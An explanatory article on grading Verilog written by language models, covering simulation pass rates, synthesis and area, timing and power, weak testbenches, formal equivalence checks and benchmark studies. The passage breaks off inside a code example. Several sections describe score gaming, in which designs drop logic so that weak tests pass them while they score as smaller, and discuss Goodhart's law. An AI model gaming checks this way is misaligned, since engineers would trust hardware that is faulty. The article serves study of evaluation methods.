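# Test scores and hardware quality in chip designs written by language models

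## From circuit description to chip, and where the scores are taken

Engineers write most digital circuits as text in a hardware description language, usually Verilog, and a chain of programs turns that text into a layout of transistors and wires that a factory can manufacture. Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write the text from an English specification. They mostly grade the result by simulating the circuit and checking its outputs. A circuit that passes can still be poor hardware. Fu, Karri and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, warn that a design may pass every check in simulation and still take up two to five times the area of an expert's version.

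Following one very small circuit through the whole process is the easiest way to see where the grade comes from and what it leaves out.

### From English to a simulated circuit

Suppose the specification reads: given three 16-bit numbers a, b and c and a one-bit signal sel, output a plus b when sel is 1, and a plus c when sel is 0. An engineer or a language model might write this:

```verilog
module pick_add (
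  input  [15:0] a, b, c,
  input         sel,
  output [15:0] res
);
  assign res = sel ? a + b : a + c;
endmodule
```

Text of this kind is called register-transfer level (RTL) code. It describes a circuit as registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next, and the logic between them. Our fragment contains only logic. On a chip, registers would supply its inputs and store its output. RTL doesn't specify how to build the adder for a plus sign, or the size or position of anything on the chip. Even so, *TimingLLM* (2026), which describes a tool for predicting a circuit's speed from its Verilog, argues that decisions at this stage dominate the chip's eventual power, speed and area.

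Anyone can check immediately whether the code compiles. The next check is simulation, in which a program called a testbench feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the right answers. *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) takes the right answers from a reference solution and uses both hand-picked input patterns and random ones that run from a few hundred to several thousand clock cycles. For a circuit as small as ours, the run takes about a second. The circuit's inputs allow some 563 trillion combinations, so a pass is good evidence of functional correctness but not proof. Simulation also tests only behaviour. The circuit has no gates yet, so its area, speed and power consumption can't be measured.

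### Gates, area and slack

Logic synthesis translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a standard-cell library, which lists the area, delay and power of every gate available in a particular manufacturing process. Most academic work uses Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool that includes a program called ABC to optimise the logic and choose the gates. Synthesis of a small block takes seconds or minutes.

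The circuit now has an area, which is the sum of the areas of its gates. For example, *RTLLM* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 30 benchmark designs, lists a hand-written 16-bit adder at 130 gates and 128 square micrometres.

The circuit also has an estimated speed. Every gate takes time to respond, and the delays add up along a route through several gates. The slowest route between two registers is the critical path, and it has to finish before the clock ticks again. Static timing analysis finds it by adding up delays, with no simulation at all. The time left over is the slack. With a clock period of 10 nanoseconds (100 MHz) and a critical path of 3.3 nanoseconds,

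$$\text{slack} = T_{\text{clock}} - t_{\text{path}} = 10 - 3.3 = 6.7\ \text{ns}.$$

*GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026) reports a slack of 6.70 ns at 100 MHz for a human-written PID controller, a circuit that keeps a machine close to a target value.

The sum above ignores the registers, which also take time. *Static Timing Analysis*, a lecture by Hsia (2026), gives a fuller example with the same 10 ns clock. The first register takes 2 ns to output its value, the longest logic path takes 5 ns, and the second register's input must be stable for 2 ns before the next tick. If the clock reaches both registers at the same moment, 1 ns of slack remains. If the logic took 7 ns, the slack would be −1 ns, and the second register might store the wrong value.

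Slack means little without the clock period. Lu and colleagues deliberately set the clock too fast for any design to meet, which made the designs easier to compare by how far they missed it. *TuRTLe* (Garcia-Gasulla, Albertí-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025), a framework that runs several benchmarks through one set of tools, instead subtracts slack from the clock period to recover the delay. In the example, that gives 10 − 6.7 = 3.3 ns again.

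Power is harder to estimate. A chip leaks static power whenever it is on, and uses dynamic power to charge and discharge wires as signals switch. Dynamic power therefore depends on how often signals switch, which depends on what the chip is doing. *DeepRTL2* (2025), which trains a model to predict circuit quality from RTL, leaves power out because an accurate estimate needs a detailed workload, which isn't available at the RTL stage. Synthesis tools still report a power figure, but it rests on an assumption about how often signals switch.

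Power, performance and area are abbreviated PPA, where "performance" means speed. People who want a single number often multiply these measures together, and a lower product is better. The area-delay product is area times critical-path delay, and some researchers also multiply by power.

### Wires and the finished chip

A netlist lists which gates connect to which, but not where they sit. Place-and-route positions the gates on the chip and draws the wires, so the wire lengths are known only after this step. Longer wires have more resistance and capacitance, which slows the signal. LibreLane's *Achieving Timing Closure*, a guide to an open-source chip design flow, describes timing checks straight after synthesis, repeatedly during layout, and at the end. The final check, which is the most accurate, uses resistances and capacitances extracted from the actual wires.

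Some problems cannot show up earlier because the first check normally treats the clock as ideal, meaning that it reaches every register at the same instant. Real clock wires have different delays, so data can arrive too soon and disturb a value that a register is still reading. According to the guide, a chip with this fault may not work at any clock speed. Repairs also increase the area beyond the synthesis estimate, because the layout tool inserts extra gates or swaps in larger ones.

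*LevelSyn* (2026), a paper on synthesis that anticipates layout, reports that the placement and routing steps of layout take several hours or even days in industrial practice. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2025) lists fabrication, packaging and testing as the last stages of the flow, after layout. Only the physical chip shows how the circuit behaves at real voltages and temperatures and under real workloads. According to Fu and colleagues, the design work behind one tape-out, the handover of a finished layout to the factory, takes months to years.

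### One behaviour, two circuits

The example circuit has an obvious alternative. Instead of computing both sums and choosing between them, choose first and add once:

```verilog
assign res = a + (sel ? b : c);
```

The two lines give the same output for every possible input, so no testbench could distinguish them. Formal equivalence checking, in which software proves that two circuits always behave alike, would confirm that they match. Read literally, though, the first line describes two adders and the second describes one. Going by the RTLLM figure, the extra adder takes up roughly 128 square micrometres. It also wastes power, because both adders switch whenever a changes and the circuit discards one of the sums.

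A synthesis tool may make this rewrite itself. Yosys' *Optimization passes*, part of the tool's manual, describes a step that finds two operations of which the circuit needs only one at a time, merges them, and moves the selector to their inputs. The demonstration script, Debian's *opt_share.ys*, applies the step to a 16-bit circuit that either adds b to a or subtracts b from a. But the tool's general optimisation command includes the step only with the option "-full", and a separate command looks for shareable hardware by a different method. So whether our two descriptions end up as the same netlist depends partly on which commands the script contains.

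One adder is not always better than two. According to Altera's *Auto Resource Sharing logic option*, a help page for software that targets reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), sharing an adder may save area but may also lower the maximum clock speed. The option is off by default. Sharing slows our circuit if sel arrives late, because a single adder has to wait for sel before it can start, while two adders can compute both sums in advance and leave sel only to pick one.

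In a made-up example, the one-adder version measures 200 square micrometres with a delay of 3.3 ns, and the two-adder version measures 330 square micrometres with a delay of 3.0 ns. Their area-delay products are 660 and 990, so the one-adder version scores clearly better. It is the right choice if the rest of the chip runs on a 10 ns clock, but it is too slow to work with a 3.1 ns clock.

Larger circuits offer far more of these choices. Susan and colleagues point to how a description shares hardware, how many selectors it chains together and how it splits work across clock cycles. A synthesis tool can undo some of these choices, but it usually will not change the overall plan of computation.

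### What it costs to look further

Each step in the flow fixes details that the previous step left open, and a measurement can only cover details that are already fixed. Simulation requires only the text of the circuit description. Measuring area requires the gates, measuring timing accurately requires the wires, and measuring power accurately requires both the wires and a workload. Fixing these details takes computer time, so the quickest measurements come first and provide the least information about the finished chip.

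The difference in running time becomes large when many designs are graded. Fu and colleagues tested 32 models on 202 tasks with five attempts at each, which makes 32,320 designs. If simulation takes roughly a second per design, synthesis a minute and layout an hour, a single processor would need nine hours to simulate them all, 22 days to synthesise them, and three years and eight months to lay them out. Using more processors would shorten these times but not change the ratios between them. Fu and colleagues simulated and synthesised the designs, and took their quality figures from the netlist.

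Researchers who use the measurements to train a model or search for better designs must take them many times. In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues (2026) report that synthesis and layout take minutes to hours per candidate, which makes repeated evaluation slow. They still use layout software in training, on small benchmark circuits and only for candidates that have already passed the testbench.

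### How simulation became the usual grade

VerilogEval and RTLLM, both from 2023, set the pattern for later benchmarks. For VerilogEval, Liu and colleagues collected 156 exercises from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog, and graded each answer by simulation. They showed that an older method, which scores generated code by its textual similarity to a reference answer, works badly for Verilog because right and wrong answers get overlapping scores.

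Their main score, which they took over from tests of Python programming, is pass@k: the chance that at least one of k generated designs passes. To estimate it, generate n designs for a problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that k designs drawn at random from the n all fail. Subtracting it from one gives the probability that at least one passes, and E denotes the average over all problems in the benchmark. If a model writes 20 designs for a problem and 5 pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@5 is about 0.81. Each design is scored only as a pass or a failure, so our one-adder and two-adder circuits get the same credit.

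RTLLM was more ambitious, with three goals: correct syntax, correct function and good quality. Lu and colleagues synthesised the generated designs with Design Compiler, a commercial tool, and compared their area, power and timing with those of human-written references. They also cautioned that passing all the tests does not guarantee a correct design. In 2023, though, function was the pressing problem, as GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, produced a working design for only 15 of the 30 tasks. Later work adopted the pass rate. Fu and colleagues describe later benchmarks in this line as grading by simulation alone, and *VeriInteresting* (2026), a study of how prompts affect generated Verilog, still treats VerilogEval as the standard for simulation-based evaluation.

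### Goal, proxy and pressure

A chip designer wants a circuit that does its job in the system around it and uses acceptable amounts of silicon, time and energy. Nobody can measure this goal directly while a model is writing Verilog. The goal also varies between products; Takeshita and colleagues note that the relative importance of power, delay and area depends on what the chip is for. A proxy is a quantity that people can measure and use in the goal's place. The pass rate, the area of a netlist and a pre-layout delay estimate are proxies for different parts of the goal, and a good proxy for one part may be useless for another.

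*EvolVE* (2026) uses a language model to search for better Verilog. When the aim is efficient hardware, it scores candidates by area times latency, which it calls a "rapid proxy". It skips power analysis, which would require recording signal activity, a slow process, on the grounds that smaller circuits tend to use less power.

How far people can trust such a shortcut depends partly on how hard they select or train for a better score. Measuring one finished design puts no pressure on the proxy, keeping the best of five candidates puts on a little, and training a model on the score for thousands of steps puts on a lot. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) is an example of heavy pressure. Its prompt contains a working circuit, the circuit's area, delay, power and the product of the three, and an instruction to write a correct version with a lower product. Later prompts add the previous attempt and its score,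 with an instruction to lower the product again.

Smaller circuits may well use less power among the designs that engineers ordinarily write, but a search that rewards only small size could find small circuits that don't save power. This is the worry behind Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

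## What a passed test shows and what it misses

A pass rate depends on the testbench as well as on the circuits. A weak testbench passes faulty circuits, and a badly built one rejects correct circuits. *AutoVeriFix* (2025), which describes a method for repairing generated Verilog, measures the first kind of error with the false positive rate, the percentage of designs that pass but are functionally wrong.

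### How a testbench reaches its verdict

The benchmark *ChipBench* (2026), which builds on VerilogEval, likewise compares each generated circuit with a reference design, using 1,000 random inputs. Other testbenches, including RTLLM's, contain the expected answers and print a fixed message if the circuit matches them all. A script then searches the simulator's output for that message.

Even this last step can go wrong, because a testbench might report a failure on one input and later print something that looks like success. Fu and colleagues therefore count a pass only if the success message appears with no failure message before it.

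### Two hundred random inputs

*Pluto* (Abdelatty, Nouh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for efficient hardware, includes the full code of one of its testbenches. It checks a circuit that counts the trailing zeros of a 32-bit number, the 0s to the right of the rightmost 1. For the binary number 1000 the answer is 3, and for an input of zero it is 32. The testbench starts with zero, then supplies a new random number at every clock tick and compares the circuit's output with that of an unoptimised reference. It stops after 200 ticks.

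The following circuit is wrong, but it would probably pass:

```verilog
module opt_model (
  input      [31:0] din,
  output reg [5:0]  dout
);
  integer i;
  always @* begin
    dout = 32;
    for (i = 11; i >= 0; i = i - 1)
      if (din[i]) dout = i;
  end
endmodule
```

The design checks only the lowest 12 bits. If any of them is 1, the output is correct. Otherwise the output is 32, which is correct only for an input of zero. Replacing the 11 with 31 would fix the error.

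Each bit of a random number is 0 half the time, so the lowest 12 bits are all 0 with probability 1/4096. The chance that 200 random inputs all miss the fault is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{4096}\right)^{200} \approx 0.95.$$

So a circuit that gives the wrong answer for 1,048,575 inputs passes the test about 95% of the time. Rerunning the test doesn't help, because Verilog's random-number function returns the same sequence on every run unless someone changes the seed. With 1,000 random inputs, the number *ChipBench* uses, the circuit would still pass 78% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would take about 12,300 random inputs.

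An engineer who thought about the circuit could catch the error with far fewer inputs. Zero and the 32 powers of two, 33 inputs in all, put the lowest 1 in every possible position. Abdelatty and colleagues say their testbenches ensure "full input space coverage", but the one they print tries about 200 of 4.3 billion possible inputs.

The faulty circuit is also smaller than a correct one because it ignores 20 of the 32 input bits, so synthesis builds no logic for them. Someone who generates many designs and keeps the smallest one that passes will therefore tend to keep this one if it turns up. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), an audit of benchmark testbenches, describes cutting functions to save area as the most common way to game scores that weigh correctness against PPA. Its own scoring gives zero to any design that fails a correctness check, however small, but this only works for faults that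 the checks can find. Hiding some of the tests during a search likewise only helps if those tests can find the fault.

### What benchmark testbenches catch

One way to measure a testbench is mutation testing, which checks whether the testbench detects errors deliberately put into a correct design. A program makes one change at a time, such as inverting an output, reversing a comparison or removing an assignment. Bhadra applied this method to version 2.0 of RTLLM, where 46 of the 50 designs were suitable.

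The testbench for the median design caught 74% of the faults. Thirteen testbenches caught every fault, but the other 33 fell below Bhadra's threshold of 95%, and three of those caught none. One of the three, for an 8-bit adder, accepted a version with the sum inverted, although that was the only fault Bhadra's program tried on the adder. Testbenches caught a smaller share of the faults in designs with more places to insert one, which are generally the larger designs. The median was 61% in the third of designs with the most faults, compared with 100% in the third with the fewest.

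These percentages show that a pass can be much stronger evidence that a design works for one design than for another in the same benchmark. They aren't false-pass rates, because language models may make different mistakes from a program that inserts faults mechanically, and some inserted changes may not affect the circuit's behaviour, in which case no test could catch them.

Bhadra's own benchmark did better, with 46 of 60 testbenches reaching the threshold. Bhadra acknowledges that the benchmark's history is a small example of Goodhart's law. Bhadra had revised ten of the testbenches to reach 95%, and seven of those ten fail under a stricter count. Part of the earlier improvement had come from excluding faults from the calculation, not from better tests.

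Circuits with registers are harder to test because their outputs depend on earlier inputs as well as current ones, so a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of inputs. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, built a much heavier random test than the ones above. It gives a circuit without registers 100,000 inputs. It runs a circuit with registers through 100 sequences of 500 clock cycles, then repeats this with resets at random moments. To check how well the test finds faults, they had the language model DeepSeek-V3 insert subtle errors into circuits with registers. The heavy test caught 65% of the errors, and a testbench written by DeepSeek-V3 caught 40%.

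Testing with 100,000 random inputs would almost certainly expose the faulty zero counter, but it would miss other faults. For example, two random 32-bit numbers match about once in 4.3 billion tries, so an equality checker that always outputs "not equal" would nearly always pass. It would also have the smallest possible area, since it needs no logic.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (Chakravertty, Koshti and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of faults in designs from three small, older models. A circuit that should recognise a sequence of bits raised its output one clock cycle early, which simple tests can miss. A traffic-light controller had no rule for unused state codes. The testbench never put the controller into such a state, so the design passed in simulation and the problem appeared only at synthesis.

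### Proof instead of samples

Instead of trying a sample of inputs, formal equivalence checking searches for any input on which two circuits differ. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025), in *NotSoTiny*, explain how this works in Yosys:

1. The tool joins the generated circuit and the reference into a larger circuit called a miter, which sends the same inputs to both.
2. Extra gates compare the outputs bit by bit and combine the results into a single signal, which is 1 as long as every bit agrees.
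3. A SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for inputs that would make the signal 0.

If no input makes the two circuits' outputs differ, the circuits are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. For the faulty zero counter, it might return 4,096, which is a 1 followed by 12 zeros in binary. The correct output is 12, but the faulty circuit outputs 32.

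Circuits with registers need a further check, because they could agree now and differ later. The tool uses induction. It shows that the circuits agree after a reset, and then that if they agree in one cycle, they also agree in the next. Ghorab and colleagues limit the induction to 30 cycles because more cycles take much more computing time. They warn that the tool could miss a fault that takes longer to appear.

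A formal check also needs a trusted reference, which *VeriInteresting* lists among its drawbacks, along with the extra computation. A counterexample proves that a design differs from the reference, but someone still has to work out where the error is, because the reference can differ from what the model was asked to build. For *VeriThoughts* (2025), a dataset of Verilog problems, researchers had a language model describe existing circuits in English and then generated new Verilog from the descriptions. They examined 50 cases in which the old and new circuits didn't match, and in 66% of them the description was wrong and the new code followed it correctly.

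Some researchers have trained models to predict whether two circuits are equivalent, which is faster than proving it. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats these predictions as a filter, not a replacement for formal checking, because a statistical prediction isn't guaranteed to be correct.

### When an optimisation changes the number of clock cycles

Pipelining is a common way to make a circuit run at a higher clock speed. The designer places registers in the middle of a long calculation so each part fits into a shorter clock period. The result then arrives one or more cycles later. If the zero counter has a register in the middle, its output is always the count for the previous input.

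An ordinary equivalence check compares the outputs of the two circuits in the same cycle. It would reject the pipelined counter because its counts, though correct, arrive one cycle late. An engineer can avoid this by delaying the reference's output by one cycle, but only if the delay is always the same. A circuit that reuses one adder over several cycles may take longer for some inputs than for others, so the checker has to match each output to its input.

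The checker also can't show whether the delay is acceptable. If the rest of the chip reads the output at a fixed moment, a design that produces the correct count a cycle late is wrong.

Benchmarks deal with this in different ways. For clocked circuits, Abdelatty and colleagues write testbenches that tolerate different delays. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (2026), which introduces a set of tasks called RTL-OPT, relies mainly on Formality, a commercial equivalence checker, and adds simulation for optimisations such as pipelining. Bhadra checks equivalence to a depth of 20 cycles for three of eight optimisation tasks. The task of reducing a circuit's area isn't one of the three, as Bhadra acknowledges, so only testing can catch a design that leaves logic out of that task. In practice, a proof is hardest to get for the rewrites that change a circuit's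 timing most.

### How many passes are false

The 1,114 tasks in *NotSoTiny* come from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that lets people have small chip designs manufactured. Each task removes one module from a design, and the model has to rewrite it using only the surrounding code. Ghorab and colleagues found that code that compiled passed the project's own tests 95–97% of the time, but the best models produced a provably equivalent module in only about 20–23% of attempts.

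Qwen3-Coder had the highest score. Its code compiled in 86.8% of attempts and was provably equivalent in 23.4%. If 96% of the compiled code passed the tests, about 72% of the code that passed had not been proven equivalent.

These passes are not necessarily all false. The model had no written specification, so it could write a sensible module that differed from the original. The checker can also fail to confirm a correct circuit. Before including a task, Ghorab and colleagues used their script to compare the reference circuit with an identical copy, and it confirmed the match for only 1,114 of 3,062 tasks. They dropped the rest, which removed the most obvious problem cases.

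The tests were also unusually weak. The median project had a single assertion, a statement that checks a result, and its tests exercised about 67% of the code. People wrote them to try out their own designs, not to grade someone else's. The 72% is therefore a poor guide to benchmarks with purpose-built tests. Ghorab and colleagues didn't run the formal check on VerilogEval or RTLLM.

*CktFormalizer* (2026) has a much lower figure for VerilogEval. An AI agent that wrote Verilog and corrected it using compiler messages passed the simulation on 147 of the 156 problems (94.2%). After synthesis, 96.6% of those designs also passed a simulation of the gates, and five failed. But this check is narrower. It finds circuits whose gates behave differently from the source code. If it uses the same inputs as before, it can't find logic that was missing from the start, so the faulty zero counter would pass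 both simulations.

Tests also reject correct designs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks language models to review Verilog, includes 120 pairs of designs with testbench results. An audit found that in six pairs the failure came from how the simulator handles timing, not from faulty logic. In some, the code contained an artificial delay that was too long for the testbench's very fast clock. These six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 cases in which the AI reviewers supposedly missed a bug.

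To measure how often tests reject correct circuits, Zhu and colleagues compared correct circuits with themselves. Their own test rejected 0.3% of them, and the testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3 rejected 7.6%. Reference designs can also be wrong. Bhadra found that RTLLM's reference divider fails its own testbench and gets 123 divided by 123 wrong.

Better testbenches would reduce both kinds of error, but writing them is slow, and language models can't yet do it reliably. *DVBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build complete verification environments, including a plan, a reference model and a working testbench. The best of 13 combinations of agent and model fully succeeded on 21.05% of the 95 tasks. Many of the testbenches ran but didn't meet all the requirements.

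### Code that simulates but can't be built

Some Verilog works in a simulator but has no sensible counterpart in hardware. For example, a programmer might count trailing zeros with a loop that checks one bit at a time until it reaches a 1. A simulator can run this loop, but the number of iterations depends on the input, and a chip has a fixed number of gates. Synthesis tools generally reject such loops unless they can work out a fixed limit on the number of iterations.

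Fu and colleagues looked for designs that got past the Verilog parser but failed in Yosys. They found 195 among 32,320 attempts, or 0.6%. The main types were:

| Type of failure | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Late syntax error | 59 | The parser accepted malformed code that Yosys rejected |
| Undefined module | 50 | The code lacked a module that the task required, usually the outermost one |
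| Non-synthesisable construct | 41 | The code used features that only work in simulation, such as loops without a fixed limit |
| Simulation command | 14 | The design contained commands that belong in a testbench, such as printing text |
| Timeout | 14 | Synthesis took longer than 30 seconds |
| Invalid nesting | 11 | The code placed one block inside another where Verilog doesn't allow it |

Proprietary models, available only through their developers' services, mostly failed late in the process. Late syntax errors made up 46% of their failures and timeouts another 12%, while no open-weight model had a timeout. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often broke basic rules. Undefined modules made up 40% of their failures, non-synthesisable constructs 29% and simulation commands 13%. Fu and colleagues suggest that open-weight models may have learned from more code written for simulation,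 but acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

Much of the contrast comes from Mistral-Nemo, the weakest of the 32 models, which produced 57 of the 195 failures, well over half of the open-weight total. Without it, both groups average between four and five failures per model, out of 1,010 attempts each.

The 195 cases aren't false passes either, because Fu and colleagues ran synthesis before simulation and these designs never reached the testbench. Other evidence suggests that synthesis rarely rejects a design that has passed a testbench.

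### Errors that come with optimisation

A model that tries to improve a working circuit can also break it. RTL-OPT has 36 tasks, each with a correct but inefficient design and a better version by an engineer. The model sees only the inefficient design and has to improve it. RTL-OPT tested four models from 2024 and 2025. They are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of error models make than of how often they make them now.

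DeepSeek R1 improved PPA in 41.7% of the tasks and beat the engineer's version in 13.9%, but only 61.1% of its designs were functionally correct. GPT-4o-mini improved PPA in 19.4% of the tasks, and 75% of its designs were correct. Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek V3 each got 69.4% of their designs correct. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* concludes that DeepSeek R1's more aggressive changes led to more errors. In a 32-bit subtractor, for example, DeepSeek R1 cut the area by 9% and the power by 13%, but the resulting design didn't behave correctly.

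The numbers support that conclusion only weakly. DeepSeek R1 produced 22 correct designs and GPT-4o-mini produced 27, but most of that difference comes from code that didn't compile. DeepSeek R1 produced 31 designs with valid syntax, compared with 35 for GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 9 of DeepSeek R1's and 8 of GPT-4o-mini's were functionally wrong, which is too small a difference to show that bolder optimisation causes more functional errors.

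The developers also inspected 40 randomly chosen designs that had valid syntax but failed the functional check, and found three main types of error:

- **Faulty control logic:** the code contained a wrong condition, for example in a comparator.
- **Too much pipelining:** the extra registers delayed the output beyond what the specification allowed.
- **Faulty sharing:** the circuit reused a register for two purposes and read an old value from it.

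Rewarding a model for speed or area encourages both pipelining and sharing. If either change introduces a fault that the check misses, the broken version can score better than a correct one.

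## Correct circuits that are larger, slower or use more power

A faulty circuit can look efficient because it leaves out logic, so a fair comparison of area, speed and power must include only circuits that work. *GRADE-RTL*, by Susan and colleagues, measures hardware quality only for generated designs that pass a formal equivalence check against a human-written reference.

### Nine models and ten circuit blocks

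The ten reference designs come from OpenCores, a library of open-source hardware. They include ciphers, multipliers, a serial port, a memory and a small processor. Nine models wrote Verilog from English descriptions of these designs. Five were specialised in RTL, such as RTLCoder and OriGen, and the other four were Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT-5 and Claude.

Each design went through five checks. Its inputs and outputs had to match the specification, the code had to compile, its modules had to fit together, and no part could be unfinished. Finally, Yosys had to prove the design equivalent to the reference, and a timeout counted as a failure. If a design failed, the model received a short message about the first failed check. It had three attempts in all.

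Seventeen of the 90 combinations of model and circuit passed. Claude accounted for seven and DeepSeek for three, while two of the specialised models had no passes. Susan and colleagues then synthesised passing designs with Genus, a commercial tool from Cadence, for a 65-nanometre manufacturing process and a 100 MHz clock. They report area, timing slack and power for 11 of the 17.

### A PID controller with nearly six times the area

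The largest difference is in the PID controller. Claude's version behaves the same as the reference and could run at almost the same clock speed, with a slack of 6.76 ns against 6.70 ns. But it takes up 5.7 times the area (27,382 square micrometres against 4,828) and uses three times the power (1.284 mW against 0.424 mW).

Susan and colleagues also took these two circuits through place-and-route. Claude's had 6,794 cells (the gates and registers from the standard-cell library) and the reference had 1,902. The two main groups of cells are combinational cells, which compute, and sequential cells, which store bits.

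| After place-and-route | Reference | Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinational cells | 1,357 | 5,190 | 3.8 |
| Sequential cells | 390 | 739 | 1.9 |
| All cells | 1,902 | 6,794 | 3.6 |

Most of the extra hardware therefore computes rather than stores. The arithmetic of a PID controller suggests why. If $e_n$ is the error at step $n$, meaning the machine's distance from its target, the controller's output is the correction

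$$u_n = (K_p + K_d)\,e_n + K_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j - K_d\,e_{n-1},$$

where the three $K$ values are settings that the user chooses. A circuit that keeps the running sum in a register needs three multiplications per step. It can have three multipliers, or it can have one and use it three times.

OpenCores' *pid controller* (2012), which is probably the reference, reuses one multiplier and one adder over nine clock cycles to produce a result. Xu's *PID controller IP Core user manual* describes an older version that has the same two units but takes 17 cycles. *PID Controller in FPGA*, a document on Intel's community site, presents it as a standard choice for a designer short of space to use one multiplier and a state machine that schedules the work, instead of separate adders and multipliers for each stage.

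Claude's cell mix is consistent with either a separate multiplier for each product or oversized multipliers. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the product of its input widths, so using 32-bit inputs instead of 16-bit ones would make it about four times as large. The similar slack slightly favours separate multipliers, because they work in parallel, whereas a wider multiplier is normally slower. Susan and colleagues conclude only that Claude's logic is organised more widely. They have published their files, so checking the Verilog could show which explanation is correct.

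Three multipliers could finish in fewer clock cycles than one. But unless this equivalence check allowed for different timing, Claude's circuit delivers its results no earlier than the reference does, so its extra area brings no benefit.

Circuits normally gain some cells during layout, and the reference grew from 1,176 cells after synthesis to 1,902 after layout. Oddly, Claude's circuit had exactly 6,794 cells both times. One of those figures may be a copy of the other, so the cell-count ratio of 3.6 after layout is less certain than the area ratio of 5.7 after synthesis.

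The task can be done correctly without a large circuit. RTLCoder's version, which also passed the equivalence check, takes up 10% less area than the reference and uses a third of the power. RTLCoder did not pass the check for any of the other nine circuits.

### Generated circuits that beat the reference

By contrast, GPT-5's version of the serial port, a UART 16550, is nearly half the size of the reference, runs faster and uses less power. The results are mixed for the Schoolbook multiplier, which multiplies large numbers by the method children learn at school.

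| Circuit | Version | Slack (ns) | Area (µm²) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UART 16550 | Reference | 7.54 | 5,734 | 0.543 |
| | Claude | 8.31 | 5,509 | 0.385 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.71 | 3,035 | 0.301 |
| Schoolbook multiplier | Reference | 2.35 | 7,385 | 2.619 |
| | Claude | 0.41 | 10,184 | 0.931 |
| | Gemini | 7.90 | 5,322 | 0.575 |
| | OriGen | 8.67 | 11,128 | 4.991 |

Claude's multiplier is 38% larger than the reference and has only 0.41 ns of slack, compared with the reference's 2.35 ns. Its critical path therefore takes 9.59 ns of the 10 ns clock period, and the delay of real wires could easily use up the rest. But it uses about a third of the reference's power. OriGen's multiplier is by far the fastest but needs the most area and power. On an FPGA, Gemini's and OriGen's versions used many more one-bit registers than the reference, which can divide a long path into shorter ones.

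Across all 11 designs, six are smaller than their references and nine use less power, so the generated hardware was not worse in general. This is partly because of the references, which engineers published as working open-source blocks without necessarily minimising their area. GPT-5's UART passed the equivalence check, so its smaller area is more likely to come from a wasteful reference than from missing functions. The power figures need more caution. The reference for the Present cipher uses 13 times as much power as Claude's version although their areas differ by less than 1%, so the gap must come from something other than size, such as how often the tool expects signals to switch.

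Some differences between correct circuits are trade-offs. Thorat, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-VeriPPA*, synthesised two 16-bit adders written by GPT-4, an older model. Both had passed a testbench. The adder GPT-4 wrote after seeing four examples could run with a clock period of 135 picoseconds, compared with 342 for the other, but it was 46% larger and used 3.8 times the power. Much of the extra power comes from running it faster, since it used only about 1.5 times as much energy per clock cycle.

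Susan and colleagues list four limits of their study:

- The references are public, so the models may have seen them in training.
- Three attempts with short messages are less help than a model would have if it could use the tools freely.
- Only the PID controller went through place-and-route, and nobody manufactured any of the chips.
- Each model had one run per circuit, although a language model can give a different answer each time.

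The last limit matters most for the PID controller. Another run of Claude might have produced a compact version, and another run of RTLCoder might have produced a large one or no working version at all. The example shows that an equivalence check can accept a circuit with nearly six times the necessary area, but it doesn't show how often Claude writes such a circuit.

### Mistakes in the plan of computation

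A stronger synthesis tool won't necessarily make up for a poor design. In *HINT*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex turn C programs into Verilog, then synthesised the results with Design Compiler's compile_ultra mode. The circuit generated for MD5, a kind of checksum, passed its tests and met the required latency of 68 clock cycles. But it measured 208,480 square micrometres, compared with 39,660 for a human-written version, and its critical path was 614 ns, compared with 32 ns. MD5 consists of 64 similar steps, so there was time to do them one by one. The long critical path is consistent with a circuit that performs many of them in a single cycle.

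The clock period for synthesis was 1,000 ns, so even the 614 ns path met the timing target, and the tool had little reason to shorten that path. But a tighter clock would probably not have fixed the problem, because logic synthesis mainly improves the gates between registers. It normally keeps the register contents in each cycle as the code specifies, so it won't spread one cycle's work over 64 cycles.

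Cheng and colleagues also had the same model write a plan before any Verilog. The plan is a restricted C-like program that fixes which units the circuit shares, what it stores and how it divides the work into steps. The model tests the plan and then translates it into Verilog. For MD5, the resulting circuit had an area of 37,250 square micrometres, slightly smaller than the human version, and a critical path of 32 ns. Planning made much less difference for DES, an old cipher, where the circuit written without a plan was only 10% larger. Each method was again run only once, and most of these circuits were tested rather than proved correct.

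Smaller choices in the code also affect the circuit that synthesis produces. The examples below come from Pluto, a benchmark by Abdelatty and colleagues in which engineers rewrote each circuit separately for area, delay and power. The savings were measured after the synthesis tool had made its own improvements.

### One adder or several

An arithmetic logic unit (ALU) carries out a processor's basic operations. The original ALU in this example comes from RTLLM and has a separate expression for each instruction. In simplified form:

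```verilog
case (op)
  ADD: r = a + b;
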